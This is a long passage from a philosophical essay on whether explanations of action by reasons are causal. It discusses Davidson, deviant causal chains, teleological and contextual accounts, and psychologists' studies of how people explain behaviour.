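C2 could still be informative even if nobody ever completes the clause. Suppose a sailor looks towards a lighthouse, and the flash of its lamp brings on a seizure in which she hallucinates a lighthouse exactly like the one in front of her. The lighthouse is there, her experience matches it, and it caused her experience, but she does not see it. Keil mentions cases of this kind, which David Lewis discussed under the name "veridical hallucination". McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, notes that causal theories of perception and knowledge have the same trouble with deviant causal chains as causal theories of action.

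We can accept that people see only what affects them, even if we can't say exactly how a thing must affect them for them to see it. Suppose a woman in a windowless room dreams of a lighthouse, and there happens to be one just like it outside. She does not see the lighthouse, and the natural explanation is that it did nothing to produce her dream. The claim that people see only what affects them is therefore substantive, because anyone who thought a matching experience was enough for seeing would have to deny it.

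C2 has the same structure. C1 requires reasons to fit actions, just as an experience must match what a person sees. C2 adds that the reasons must cause the actions, which Ginet denies. C2 is therefore still a substantive claim, even though it fails to exclude the climber.

Davidson had complained that his opponents left the "because" in reason explanations unanalysed. His own analysis is unfinished, and he thinks that nobody can finish it. He can still say that he has supplied part of an analysis, but he can no longer reject a non-causal account merely because it leaves something unanalysed.

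Another risk is that whatever excludes the climber will also play the role Davidson gave to causation. Hunter (2015) argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson agreed with Anscombe that people who act intentionally must be aware of what they are doing. The climber has no such awareness of letting go, except perhaps by noticing that his hands have slipped. Hunter wonders why Davidson did not simply use this requirement to exclude him. One explanation he considers is that Davidson did not see how awareness could help explain why someone acted for one reason rather than another.

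A man who runs for company and a man who runs to lose weight are both aware that they are running, so we cannot tell from that awareness which reason each man has. If we add that each is aware of what he is running *for*, we have something close to the accompanying intention that Ginet puts in place of causation. Guidance and sensitivity are different, because causalists understand them as ways for an intention to cause a movement. Someone who uses them to exclude the climber keeps C2 and adds to it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks we should instead stop trying to rescue causal theories from deviant chains and build an account of action on the agent's control.

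### Whether purpose is basic

Sehon thinks deviant chains show that causalists have the wrong aim. He holds that we explain an action by saying what it was directed at, and that we cannot reduce this to facts about what caused it. When the climber loosened his hold, his movement was not directed at anything, and Sehon does not think we need a special kind of cause to explain why. George Wilson similarly sees in the failed proposals "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction". In his later book *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Sehon still argued that the proposed solutions fail, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

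Barry replies that they have treated two claims as one. Causalists hold that explaining an action by its purpose explains it causally, but they need not hold that we can define purposes without mentioning purposes. Davidson accepted the causal claim and rejected reductions of the mental to the physical, so he would have expected the failure to find a definition. Barry's reply is convincing about C2, but it does not help causalists who wanted to say what acting for a reason is without mentioning reasons.

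Barry also thinks non-causalists have a version of the same problem. Andy is a terrible basketball player who believes he is good at free throws. He throws the ball wildly, intending to score by that very throw, and it veers to the right. An onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch, which turns on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy has the kind of intention that Ginet and Wilson require, but he does not score intentionally.

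The example shows that non-causalists also need an account of when people bring about a result intentionally, but it does not refute Ginet. The condition Barry quotes from him is about what makes it true that someone did one thing *in order to* do another, and Andy did throw the ball in order to score. Barry admits that a movement caused by nerves may not be a problem for Ginet, since the person does not intend anything by it. Ginet can therefore say that the climber intended nothing by the loosening of his hands. But Ginet's condition applies only to something that is already an action, so it does not explain why letting go deliberately is an action and losing one's grip is not.

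The abstract of *Reasons and Action Explanation* similarly distinguishes two problems that deviant chains raise. They threaten the attempt to reduce action to causes, but they also raise the question of how an agent's reasons guide her, which is a problem for any theory of action. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, sees a stalemate, in which causalists have no causal account of deviance and their opponents have difficulty with counterfactual situations.

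Sehon relies on counterfactual situations to say when behaviour is directed at a goal. On his view, as Barry explains it, someone who does one thing in order to achieve another would, other things being equal, have done something different if the goal had required it. Suppose the climber could have got rid of the weight only by gripping a release handle more tightly, and that he knew this. A man who was trying to get rid of it would have tightened his grip, but the climber's nerves would still have loosened his. Bishop would exclude the climber on nearly the same grounds, because the climber's hands would not have followed a different intention. The causalist says that hands follow an intention because it causes them to move as they do, but Sehon denies that the explanation needs this addition.

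## Weaker causal claims and accounts without causes

Bishop and Sehon give nearly the same account of why the climber's letting go was not intentional, but Bishop calls his account causal and Sehon does not. Perhaps causalists and non-causalists disagree only about the word "causal". Some causalists no longer claim that reasons are causes, only that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. If this weaker claim is no different from non-causalism, the emptiness charge succeeds against it.

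### Giving up reasons as causes

In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez separates two claims that causalists often make together:

- When we explain an action by giving the agent's reason for it, we explain it causally.
- The reason is a mental state or event, and it causes the action.

Many causalists accept the claim about explanation because they accept the claim about mental causes, but some accept only the first. Alvarez cites Jennifer Hornsby, William Child and Helen Steward for ways of developing this position. Its defenders agree with Davidson that only causation can distinguish the reason for which someone acted from a reason she merely had. But they conclude only that the "because" in a reason explanation is causal, not that the agent's reason is an item in her that caused the action.

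An explanation can be causal without naming a cause. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, gives the example of a driver who crashed because he was drunk. The event that sent the car off the road was perhaps his turning the wheel too late, and we may know nothing about it. His being drunk is not such an event, but it still explains the crash causally, because it helps us understand why whatever happened at the wheel led to a crash.

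In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) argues that causalists should never have gone beyond sentences of the form "She did it because she wanted to". Suppose a woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer, either by slipping a sleeping tablet into the leading performer's drink or by failing to turn up. Her wanting revenge explains what she did equally well in both cases. But "Her desire caused her bodily movement" could be true only if she used the tablet, because if she failed to turn up, no movement of hers was her spoiling the show. Hornsby finds it implausible that we switch to another kind of explanation when the agent did not move. She also thinks philosophers who describe desires as causing movements confuse a state a person is in with a thing inside the person.

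Davidson moved some way towards this position. As Queloz reports, Davidson wrote in 1999 that beliefs and intentions "are not little entities lodged in the brain", and that a change in someone's attitudes is a change in the person. Kietzmann thinks that even C2, the condition that the primary reason for an action is its cause, is best read as a claim about causal explanation. On his reading, the cause can be an event connected with the desire, such as the agent's coming to believe something, rather than the desire itself.

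### What the weaker claim rules out

We can test the weaker claim on D'Oro's trip to Dublin, where the conference and the city each gave her a reason to go. Suppose she went to hear the papers and her wish to see the city had nothing to do with it. Causalists and non-causalists can agree that she went because she wanted to hear the papers. To find out what calling this explanation causal adds, we can ask what would make the causal claim false.

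Alvarez mentions the suggestion that reason explanations support claims about what would otherwise have happened, and that empirical generalizations back these claims up. For example, if D'Oro had not wanted to hear the papers at a conference, she would have stayed at home. But non-causalists make such claims too. D'Oro asks whether she would have gone if the conference had been in Reading, or at a hotel next to Milan's Malpensa airport. She treats the answer only as evidence about which reason makes most sense of her trip, so she could in principle accept a reason explanation even where the action did not depend on the reason. Sehon, however, uses such claims to say what it is for someone to have a goal, so a causalist who offers nothing else has not yet disagreed with him.

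The causalist might reply that this kind of dependence is causation. Capraru points out that on several theories of causation, including the interventionist one, it is hard to deny that reasons cause actions. But if we adopt such a theory for this purpose, Sehon counts as a causalist without changing his mind about what people do or why they do it.

Child (2020), in *Economics, Agency, and Causal Explanation*, bases his argument instead on what reason explanations explain. He agrees that many uses of "because" are not causal. Seven is prime because only one and seven divide it, and a striker is offside because no defenders were between her and the goalkeeper when her teammate passed the ball. These sentences explain why something counts as prime or as offside. But when we explain why D'Oro went to Dublin, we explain why something happened. Child holds that only a causal explanation can do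 this, and that an event without causes has no explanation.

He contrasts this with an argument about the Parthenon Marbles. Someone may accept several reasons for the British Museum to return them to Athens, but think that they should go back *because* Athens would be a better place to display them. No causal relation distinguishes this reason from the others, since that person is explaining why returning the Marbles would be right, not why anything happened. But if the museum did return them for this reason, Child would call our explanation of why it did so causal.

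This gives Child an answer to Dancy, who thinks that acting in the light of a reason may be a basic relation that we can't explain in other terms. Child can accept this and still call the relation causal. Perhaps we can't explain pushing in other terms either, but someone who pushes a door open causes it to open.

Child's principle is plausible if we restrict it to changes in the person or thing itself. D'Oro's trip was such a change, since it took her across the Irish Sea. The woman who becomes a widow looks like a counterexample to the unrestricted principle, because her husband's death explains why she became a widow but did not cause her to become one. Child could answer that she may not have changed in any way herself, and that the death explains only why she now counts as a widow.

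Non-causalists can still resist the argument. Queloz notes that they can reverse it by saying that reason explanations explain why things happen without being causal, so Child's principle is false. They can also deny that reason explanations explain why anything *happened*. Hornsby denies this too, though she believes that reason explanations are causal. If we ask why someone offered his friend aspirins, she says, we want to know why he did that, not why an event of offering occurred, and we learn that he wanted to relieve his friend's headache. People also have reasons for letting a telephone ring, and then there is no event to explain. Child would have to add that explaining why someone did not do something is causal as well.

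Another danger is that Child's principle is true only because of how he uses the word "causal". If he calls any explanation of why something happened "causal", a non-causalist who reverses the argument is only refusing to use his word. To show that he means more, a causalist has to say how D'Oro's wanting to hear the papers bears on her going.

Queloz offers the clearest answer, using a story of Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein imagines walking along a river with his student James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have hated him without realizing it, or he may have been pointing at a church steeple. Suppose he was pointing because he thought Wittgenstein would enjoy the sight. On Queloz's view, noticing the steeple caused Taylor to stretch out his arm. His desire to please Wittgenstein did not cause the movement, but it explains why noticing the steeple did.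 Similarly, D'Oro's wanting to hear the papers explains why reading the invitation led her to accept it.

The weaker claim still rules something out, even though it does not require that reasons be events or that laws connect them with actions. Suppose the driver was drunk, but one of his tyres burst and would have sent any driver off the road. Then it is false that he crashed because he was drunk. Similarly, D'Oro already wanted to see Dublin when she read the invitation, but in our version this had no bearing on what she did about it. If her wish to hear the papers had had no bearing on it either, a causalist like Queloz would have to deny that she went because she wanted to hear them, however well that explanation fitted everything else we knew about her. Someone who thinks that a reason explains an action simply by making sense of it need not accept this.

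### Wilson and Sehon on goals

Non-causalists also have to explain why hearing the papers was D'Oro's reason for going and seeing the city was not. George Wilson and Scott Sehon answer that only hearing the papers was her goal. Explanations by goals are called teleological. *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism* presents Wilson's basic idea as the claim that a person does something intentionally if and only if she does it in order to do something.

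Davidson could accept this equivalence and keep his view. He would say that D'Oro boarded her plane *in order to* hear the papers only if a suitable desire and belief caused her to board it in the right way. Wilson often suggests that he and Davidson disagree about whether we can reduce talk of goals to talk of causes. But according to *Wilson's teleological alternative*, if this were their only disagreement, it would be hard to accept that Wilson had answered Davidson's challenge. Child's reply to Dancy shows why, since a relation we can't reduce to anything simpler may still be causal.

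A teleologist therefore needs another reason to deny that goals explain causally. Sehon gave one in *Reasons and Causes*, a 2013 collection of essays on Davidson's paper. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that mental states could cause behaviour only if they were identical with physical states. He adds that mental states could exist without this identity, so commonsense psychology does not require it. Since causalists claim to be describing commonsense psychology, Sehon concludes that causalism is false.

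The reviewer suggests that causalists could follow Davidson and accept the identity. They could also point out that people often make causal claims without knowing everything these claims commit them to. People knew that wine made them drunk long before they knew the chemistry of alcohol. In any case, Sehon's argument is about mental states as causes, so it does not apply to Hornsby, who thinks that reason explanations are causal but doesn't think that mental states are items that cause movements.

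Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, makes a similar point about another of Sehon's arguments. Sehon holds that if our everyday explanations of behaviour were causal, we could reduce commonsense psychology to physical science, which he thinks we can't do. Stoutland replies that many of these explanations are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physics.

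Sehon would identify D'Oro's goal by asking what she would have done if achieving it had required a different action. Suppose the organizers had moved the conference to Cork at the last minute. She would have gone to Cork if she was travelling to hear the papers, but kept her ticket and missed the conference if she was travelling to see Dublin. This distinguishes her two reasons without mentioning causes. But a critic will ask why she would have gone to Cork if her goal was to hear the papers. A causalist can say that her wish to hear them would have influenced her response to the news. Sehon has to treat it as a basic fact that this was her goal, or find some other answer. A review of his later book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions the objection that he leaves open what makes teleological explanations true.

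This objection is not decisive, because every account has to treat something as basic, and many causalists treat causation that way. But it does show that, although Sehon can say how D'Oro would have behaved, he gives up using her wish to hear the papers to explain causally why she would have behaved that way.

Löhrer's *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (2016) defends a teleological account on which we explain a rational person's action by the value she is pursuing. For example, D'Oro might have gone to Dublin for the value of discussing philosophy. This tells us more about what she found worthwhile about going, but she also valued seeing the city. To say why only one of these values explains her trip, Löhrer still needs to say what it is for her to have pursued one and not the other.

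### What D'Oro's partner wanted to know

When D'Oro's partner Mark, who had been doing the school run in rainy Stoke-on-Trent, teased her about her holiday, he was wondering whether she had really gone for the city. In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro denies that he was asking what had made her body move towards the airport. She thinks he was asking which of two arguments would be decisive for someone like her. One of them runs as follows:

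1. There is a metaphilosophy conference in Dublin.
2. I want to hear papers on metaphilosophy.
3. So I go to Dublin.

The other argument is about seeing the city. D'Oro might use either argument beforehand to decide whether to go to Dublin, and Mark might use the same one afterwards to understand why she went. In both cases, she says, the argument presents going as the rational thing to do. She therefore rejects Davidson's idea that some reasons merely justify an action while others also cause it. In her view, there is only one kind of reason, which people can use either to decide what to do or to explain what someone has done. The argument can explain the trip even if nobody has gone through it, even silently.

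Julia Tanney has a similar view. In a passage that Capraru quotes, she writes that a reason allows a puzzled person "to see the action in a new, sense-making light". Contextual accounts like hers and D'Oro's explain an action by placing it in the context of a person's life. On such accounts, the answer to Davidson's challenge is that D'Oro went for the papers if they make more sense of her trip than the city does, given everything else about her.

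D'Oro does not think her own word settles why she made the trip. If she told Mark she went for the city, he might suspect her of being a workaholic who likes to seem easygoing. If she told him she went for the papers, he might believe she had thought about nothing else, but still suspect that she would have found them less tempting in a duller place. She also allows that both reasons may explain her trip, in which case insisting on one would be a mistake.

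Capraru objects that contextual accounts make people too rational. If the correct explanation is always the one that makes most sense of an action, he argues, then nobody puts off work for a short-sighted reason when they have better reasons not to. This overlooks that D'Oro asks what makes sense *given what the person is like*. If a man regularly puts off tedious jobs, his desire to avoid tedium makes good sense of why he spent the morning tidying his desk.

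But weakness of will is a problem for one version of the view. Queloz, who defends an account like D'Oro's on Wittgenstein's behalf, says that the agent's reason is the one she thinks outweighs the others. Weak-willed people, however, act for reasons that they themselves rank lower. Suppose D'Oro thought the papers were a much better reason for going to Dublin than the city was, but went for the city anyway. To identify her reason correctly, a contextualist has to look beyond her ranking to the rest of her behaviour, such as whether she skipped most of the sessions and spent both days in museums.

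Child would say that this behaviour is evidence of what caused her to go. He compares our evidence about reasons with that of birdwatchers, who can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and by how sustained it is. They do this without asking about causes, but they are discovering which bird produced the song. Queloz replies that this shows only that the difference between D'Oro's two reasons *could* be causal, whereas Davidson needed to show that it has to be. Queloz is right about what Davidson needed, but the hours in the museums do not support the contextual account over the causal one either, because a causalist would also expect someone who went for the city to spend her time in them.

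### Starting the car to visit grandma

People often explain one thing they are doing by mentioning something larger they are doing. In Capraru's example, a woman asked why she is starting the car says that she is visiting her grandmother. Michael Thompson, following Anscombe, thinks we should accept such answers as they stand. Philosophers call this view naive action theory because it explains actions without mentioning desires or beliefs. The visit does not cause her to start the car, because starting the car is the first part of the visit.

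Stoutland makes a similar point about bodily movements. In a passage that Leiter Reports (2011) quotes, he denies that skiing consists in causing one's skis to move. In his view, the skier's movements belong to a structured activity that is more than their sum.

If someone at the airport had asked D'Oro why she was boarding the plane, she could have answered that she was going to a conference. But she was also visiting Dublin, and boarding the plane was just as much a part of that visit. So we can't tell which reason she boarded for just by asking what larger activity her boarding belonged to.

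Anscombe can say more because she holds that people have *practical knowledge* of their intentional actions, meaning that they know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. Kietzmann answers Davidson's challenge by proposing that the reason for which someone acts is the one that figures in her practical knowledge. D'Oro knows that she is boarding the plane to hear the papers. She also knows that the plane will take her to a city she wants to see, but that fact does not figure in her practical knowledge as a reason for boarding.

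Following Aquinas, Anscombe calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Kietzmann takes this to mean mainly that practical knowledge is a formal cause, which makes a movement the kind of action it is. When D'Oro walks to the gate, her practical knowledge makes the walk part of a trip to a conference, but it need not set her legs in motion. So Anscombe, like Collingwood, could use the word "cause" without being a causalist of Davidson's kind.

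Davidson gave a counterexample to the claim that acting intentionally requires practical knowledge of what one is doing. A man presses hard as he writes because he means to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. According to Kietzmann, Thompson replies that someone can *be doing* something even while it is going badly, as long as he can improve on it or try again. If the last copy is too faint, the man can write the page again. Kietzmann admits that the reply doesn't help when someone has only one chance.

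But the example is a stronger objection to Anscombe's general claim than to Kietzmann's answer to Davidson's challenge, because the man knows why he is pressing so hard even though he doesn't know whether he is making ten copies. People who are wrong about their own reasons are a harder case for Kietzmann.

The philosopher Megan Fritts has tried to answer the challenge for naive action theory without relying on practical knowledge. As Capraru explains her account, D'Oro is boarding the plane because she is going to the conference if two things are true: she is going to it, and she would not be boarding the plane if she weren't. Fritts considers a woman who buys eggs only because she fancies the farmer who sells them, though she also plans to make omelettes. Fritts rejects the suggestion that the woman would have bought the eggs even if the farmer had been away. If the omelettes really play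 no part in her trip to the stall, Fritts argues, something else would also have to change before she would go for their sake.

Capraru invents a case that avoids this answer. He goes to the supermarket because avocados are discounted that day. He is also running out of yogurt but never thinks about it. Without the discount, he would have checked his usual list, noticed that he needed yogurt and gone anyway, just as Hutto would have washed up without his friend's visit. The discount was still his reason for going, so Fritts's account gives the wrong result.

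### Whether rationality would be a coincidence

Capraru raises a new challenge for non-causalists, the argument from coincidence. He asks them to explain without causes why people so often do what they have reason to do, and argues that none of their accounts explains it well.

Wilson comes close to one when he calls it "a fundamental fact about genuine agency" that someone with no goal in view will not even try to act. But Capraru points out that, with a strong enough reason, people would also often have done things they did not do. For example, D'Oro would probably have gone to Reading that week if her favourite philosopher had been speaking there. This is not true by definition, because people sometimes fail to do what they have strong reasons to do.

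Capraru also doubts that human rationality is a fundamental fact, because it comes and goes with ordinary factors such as sleep. He imagines being so short of sleep that he eats a whole meringue pie for lunch, though he had meant to share it with dinner guests. The next day, after a good night's sleep, he eats sensibly again.

Sehon accepts that each goal-directed action has a causal story behind it, but says that physical scientists will not find anything common to all these stories. Capraru agrees about physics. But we can't learn from physics what all cases of natural selection have in common either, and biologists still use natural selection to explain why organisms suit their environments. Cognitive scientists may likewise find a general causal account of how people come to do what they have reason to do.

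Naive action theorists have to explain why the parts of our larger actions fit together. For example, Capraru reliably buys eggs when he is making omelettes. But his making omelettes does not entail that he will buy eggs, because he could be making them and fail because he has no eggs.

D'Oro or Tanney might say that reasons and actions agree because of how we interpret people. If we ascribe desires to someone partly by asking what would make sense of her behaviour, we should expect those desires to make sense of it. Davidson's own view that interpreters must find people largely rational also suggests this.

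Capraru replies that we can also use people's reasons to predict what they will do. Suppose D'Oro tells Mark in March that she wants to hear the papers, and he correctly predicts that she will go to the conference in June. Mark knew about her desire before the trip, so he did not attribute it to her to make sense of a trip she had already made. If she had stayed at home, he could still have found her largely rational. So the need to find people rational can't explain why his prediction was correct.

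Non-causalists could look for a common cause of reasons and actions, perhaps something in the brain that produces people's reasons and then the actions that fit them, as Tantalus's hammer produces both the moving shadow and the clang. Capraru accepts that this would meet his challenge, but notes that nobody has found such a cause.

A better response is to accept that having reasons influences what people do, but deny that this is what we mean when we explain an action by a reason. Von Wright, as Kietzmann describes his later view, accepts that bodily movements have causes in the nervous system, but he thinks that asking for a person's reason is different from asking for these causes. D'Oro's followers could similarly leave psychologists to explain why people are so often rational, and insist that Mark was asking about something else.

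Capraru says it would not be unreasonable to explain actions by whatever makes sense of them and take no position on whether reasons also cause actions. He objects to Tanney and D'Oro because they deny that reasons are causes. He doesn't defend the claim that we present a reason as a cause whenever we explain an action by it, and says he doesn't know whether it is true. His argument therefore supports almost the opposite of Hornsby's view. It gives us grounds to think that having a reason helps to cause an action, but not that we give a causal explanation when we mention the reason.

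Capraru tries to go further. Suppose reasons always cause the actions people do for them, but an accompanying intention makes the papers, and not the city, D'Oro's reason. Then the reason that causes an action would always be the one the intention picks out, and he thinks this would be another coincidence. But someone who accepts that reasons cause actions can easily explain this match. D'Oro's wish to hear the papers caused her to intend to go for that purpose, and this intention caused her to go. Capraru's argument therefore gives us no reason to think that causation, and not the intention, makes something the reason for which a person acted.

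### The sentences in dispute

Sandis reports that von Wright blamed much of the debate about causes in history on muddles over concepts and words. His student Stoutland later thought the same about the dispute between von Wright and Davidson. Kietzmann disagrees, because he thinks that von Wright and Davidson had different views of what makes an explanation of an action true. In the case of the Dublin trip, we can separate the sentences on which the parties agree from those on which they do not:

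- *D'Oro went to Dublin because she wanted to hear the papers.* Everyone can accept this.
- *Events in her nervous system caused her body to move as it did.* Everyone can accept this too.
- *Her wanting to hear the papers was part of how she came to go, as a driver's drunkenness can be part of how he comes to crash.* Child and Queloz accept this, and Capraru's argument supports it. Non-causalists are divided. According to Capraru, Sehon seems to reject it for all actions and Ginet only for free ones, while Wilson hints that it could be right.
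- *If her wanting to hear the papers had not been part of how she came to go, it would be false that she went because she wanted to hear them.* Queloz has to accept this. D'Oro rejects it, because she thinks that what went on in her mind is irrelevant to whether the explanation is correct.
- *Her wanting to hear the papers was a state or event in her, and it caused her to go.* Most causalists of Davidson's kind accept this, but Hornsby does not.

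Even the weakest view that deserves to be called causalism must include the claim about what would make the explanation false. Someone who rejects that claim but still calls the explanation of D'Oro's trip causal disagrees with her only about how to use the word "causal".

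## Everyday explanation and mistaken reasons

When D'Oro's partner asked why she had really gone to Dublin, neither of them used the word "cause". Davidson thought people who ask and answer such questions still assume that reasons cause actions. At the start of his 1963 paper, he called this view, causalism, the "ancient—and common-sense—position". If he was right, a philosopher who says D'Oro's reason explains her trip, but not causally, leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean.

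A view can be common sense either because most people would accept it if asked or because they rely on it without having any opinion about it. A child who says that the dog chewed a slipper because it was bored has probably never thought about causation. She may still be making a causal claim, just as a father who calls his daughter's inflamed skin sunburn is claiming that the sun inflamed it.

Capraru uses "conceptual causalism" for the claim that our concept of acting for a reason includes the idea of a cause. He finds this claim in Davidson's later remark, "A reason is a rational cause". As Capraru points out, reasons could cause actions even if our concept had nothing to do with causes. Our concept could also include the idea of a cause even though reasons don't cause actions. Similarly, people who spoke of the sun's rising once meant that it moved around the earth, and they were wrong.

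### The wording and the ancient precedents

In his 1969 article *Reasons and Causes*, Joseph Margolis quotes the journal version of Davidson's paper as calling rationalization "a species of ordinary causal explanation". The version in Davidson's collected essays omits "ordinary".

In his introduction to the collection, Davidson says he removed some blunders and "stylistic uglinesses" but otherwise left his early views alone, because it would be mean-spirited to change them after critics had attacked them. He doesn't mention this change. The rest of the book counts against reading it as a quiet retreat to a vaguer claim. In the reprinted paper, a few pages later, he still argues that we need "the ordinary notion of cause" to understand reasons. He adds in the introduction that without the concept of cause, our picture of the universe would split into "a diptych of the mental and the physical".

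Unlike Collingwood, Davidson did not give "cause" a special sense for human affairs. This makes his appeal to common sense riskier, because he has to show that people who explain what someone did are using the same notion of cause they use to explain a broken window, whether or not they realize it.

The claim that the view is ancient is easier to check. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates considers why he is sitting in prison awaiting execution. He says that explaining this by the arrangement of his bones and sinews leaves out the true cause, which is that the Athenians thought it better to condemn him and he thought it better to stay and accept the sentence. If he had thought otherwise, he says, his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

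Socrates' word for "cause", *aitia*, applies to almost anything that answers the question "why?" So although he sounds like a causalist here, a critic can translate the word as "explanation", and on that translation he says nothing that Anscombe would have denied. We can therefore doubt whether "cause" means more than "explain" in Plato as much as in Davidson.

Aristotle gives Davidson better support. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that the origin of action is choice, and by origin he means what the movement comes from, not what it is for. Choice comes from desire and from reasoning about how to reach an end. This is efficient causality, the kind Davidson had in mind. Aristotle also counted a thing's purpose among its causes, which taken alone would suit Davidson's opponents. He did not think that causes had to be events, however, and was willing to call a sculptor the cause of a statue.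 The view that desire and thought bring about what we do can fairly be called ancient, but Davidson's more exact claim that one event causes another is much younger.

### How causalism became obvious again

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. The example comes from Stewart Candlish and Nic Damnjanovic's history of the dispute, *Reasons, actions, and the will: The fall and rise of causalism*. They give Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

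Many of Davidson's opponents had published in *Studies in Philosophical Psychology*, a series of short books that began in 1957. Davidson later joked that Hempel had been swimming against a "current of small red books". In a review quoted by Sandis, published in 1963, the same year as Davidson's paper, Raziel Abelson called the series "nothing less than a major philosophical revolution". Abelson expected it to have a profound effect on psychology and the social sciences by showing that it was absurd to model them on natural science.

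The revolutionaries had predecessors too. Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher who died in 1911, wrote that we explain nature but understand the life of the soul. Sandis connects the red books with this tradition, though one of their first reviewers remarked that none of the writers he had read seemed to know Dilthey's work. So Davidson was only partly right to present non-causalism as a view urged by "recent writers".

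Their position weakened within a few years. In 1969 Margolis still wanted to distinguish explanation by reasons from explanation by causes, but he thought nobody could do it by "reversing the clock". He accepted Davidson's point that we can redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, and thought the distinction could survive only as a much smaller claim. By 2016 Sehon was complaining, in a passage Queloz quotes, that causalism had become "a central dogma" in much of the philosophy of mind.

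None of this is good evidence about common sense. People presumably explained their actions in much the same way in 1975 as in 1955, while philosophers changed their minds about what those explanations meant. If the philosophers of the 1950s could misread everyday explanation so badly, their successors could have too. It is also unclear how much the successors agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is that reason explanations are "somehow" causal explanations. Candlish and Damnjanovic define causalism more strictly, as the view that such explanations explain one event by another. Many philosophers who find the looser view obvious, including Hornsby, would reject the stricter one.

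### Samantha's return to Patna

The word "caused" sounds wrong when we talk about what people do, which is odd if causalism is common sense. Someone who heard that Gilbert's decision had caused him to kneel might think he had knelt involuntarily.

In "Freedom to Act", Davidson argues that an action may have a cause without that cause making the agent do it. It makes little difference whether we say that the heat caused a flower to wilt or that it caused the wilting of the flower. But "The heat caused Samantha to return to Patna" suggests that she was not free to stay, whereas "The heat caused Samantha's return to Patna" does not. He thinks that desires work the same way. "Desire caused him to do it" could serve as an excuse, while "Desire was the cause of his doing it" leaves open whether he acted freely.

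Suppose Samantha had taken a job somewhere even hotter than Patna. One afternoon she decided that no salary was worth the heat and booked a seat on the night train back. The heat helped cause her return, but only because she minded it and thought she could get away from it. Nothing here suggests that she lost control of herself.

Davidson had already suggested in 1963 why the causes of our actions seem to compel us. We tend to assume that a cause requires a causer, so we ask who caused my action. If I did, I must have done something else to cause it, and we can ask who caused that. If I didn't, I seem to be a victim of whoever or whatever did. Davidson answers that some causes have no agent behind them. A change in what I want can cause my action without anyone using it to control me. Margolis, though he was defending the other side, found no convincing reason to think that a cause would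 make a person a helpless victim.

This removes an objection to causalism, but it does not show that everyday explanations are causal. "My longing for cooler weather caused my return" doesn't suggest compulsion, yet hardly anyone would say it outside a philosophy seminar. Not everyone finds such wording awkward, though. When Pigden asked students whether a desire for light had caused Alice to flip a switch, most said yes. People seldom use "cause" when giving reasons for actions, so we can't learn much from their reactions to it about what they mean by "because". It is better to look at how they explain behaviour.

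### How people sort explanations

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied this since the 1990s. In *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), he and Joshua Knobe first asked 159 students to rate how intentional twenty behaviors were, such as sweating and watering one's plants, on an eight-point scale. Half of the students received a definition of "intentional", which made no real difference. The ratings of any two students had an average correlation of 0.64, and a single student's ratings had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. The students evidently shared a concept of intentionality that they had never discussed.

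In later work Malle asked people to explain behaviour and classified their answers. They explained behaviour they thought unintentional with what he calls cause explanations, such as that Anne was sweating because the room was hot. They mostly explained behaviour they thought intentional by giving the person's reasons, but they also used a kind of explanation that philosophers had largely neglected, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. If Ian worked fourteen hours a day last month, someone may say that a project was due, which was presumably Ian's own reason. Someone else may say that Ian is driven to achieve, which helps explain how he came to have reasons for working so hard but need not have been one of those reasons.

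Malle and his colleagues tested the distinction in 2000 by adding a clause saying that the person was unaware of what the explanation cited. It makes little sense to say that Ian worked such long hours because a project was due, though he had no idea that one was due. It makes much more sense to say that he did it because he is driven to achieve, though he is not aware of being driven. Participants likewise judged that the added clause made less sense with the first kind of explanation than with the second.

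Malle contrasts reasons with causes, and his participants observed the contrast, but this doesn't show that ordinary people are non-causalists. "Cause explanation" is Malle's own label. His participants treated a reason as something the person had to be aware of, whereas the heat in a room can make someone sweat without her noticing it. Davidson would agree, because C1 requires the agent to have a belief about what she is doing. He called rationalization a *species* of causal explanation, and people can distinguish it from other species without denying that it is causal.

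The explanations from causal history lend Davidson some support. Ian's drive to achieve explains his long hours by explaining how he came to have his reasons. If the drive helped cause those reasons, it would be natural to think that the reasons in turn caused the work. Samantha's return looks similar, with a chain running from the heat to the night train. But a chain of explanations can begin with a causal step and end with a non-causal one. An icy road can cause a man's death, and his death then explains why his wife is a widow, but not by causing her to be one. Malle's participants did not have to say whether Ian's reasons caused his work or explained it in some non-causal way.

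### Being wrong about why one did it

Philosophers also doubted that everyday explanations of our own actions were causal because we usually know at once, without investigating, why we are doing something. Wittgenstein drew attention to this in the *Blue Book*, lecture notes that circulated from the 1930s. A claim about what caused an action is a hypothesis, which further experience may support or undermine, but a person does not state her own reason as a hypothesis. Davidson names the *Blue and Brown Books* as an influential source of the view he was attacking, and Queloz describes this authority over one's own reasons as the basis of the Wittgensteinian case against causalism.

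Davidson replies with an example. Suppose you say, "I am poisoning Charles because I want to save him pain." You may be wrong that you are poisoning Charles, since you may be drinking from the poisoned cup yourself. You may also be wrong about your reason. You do want to save Charles pain, but you also want him out of the way, and you would much prefer to act from the kinder motive.

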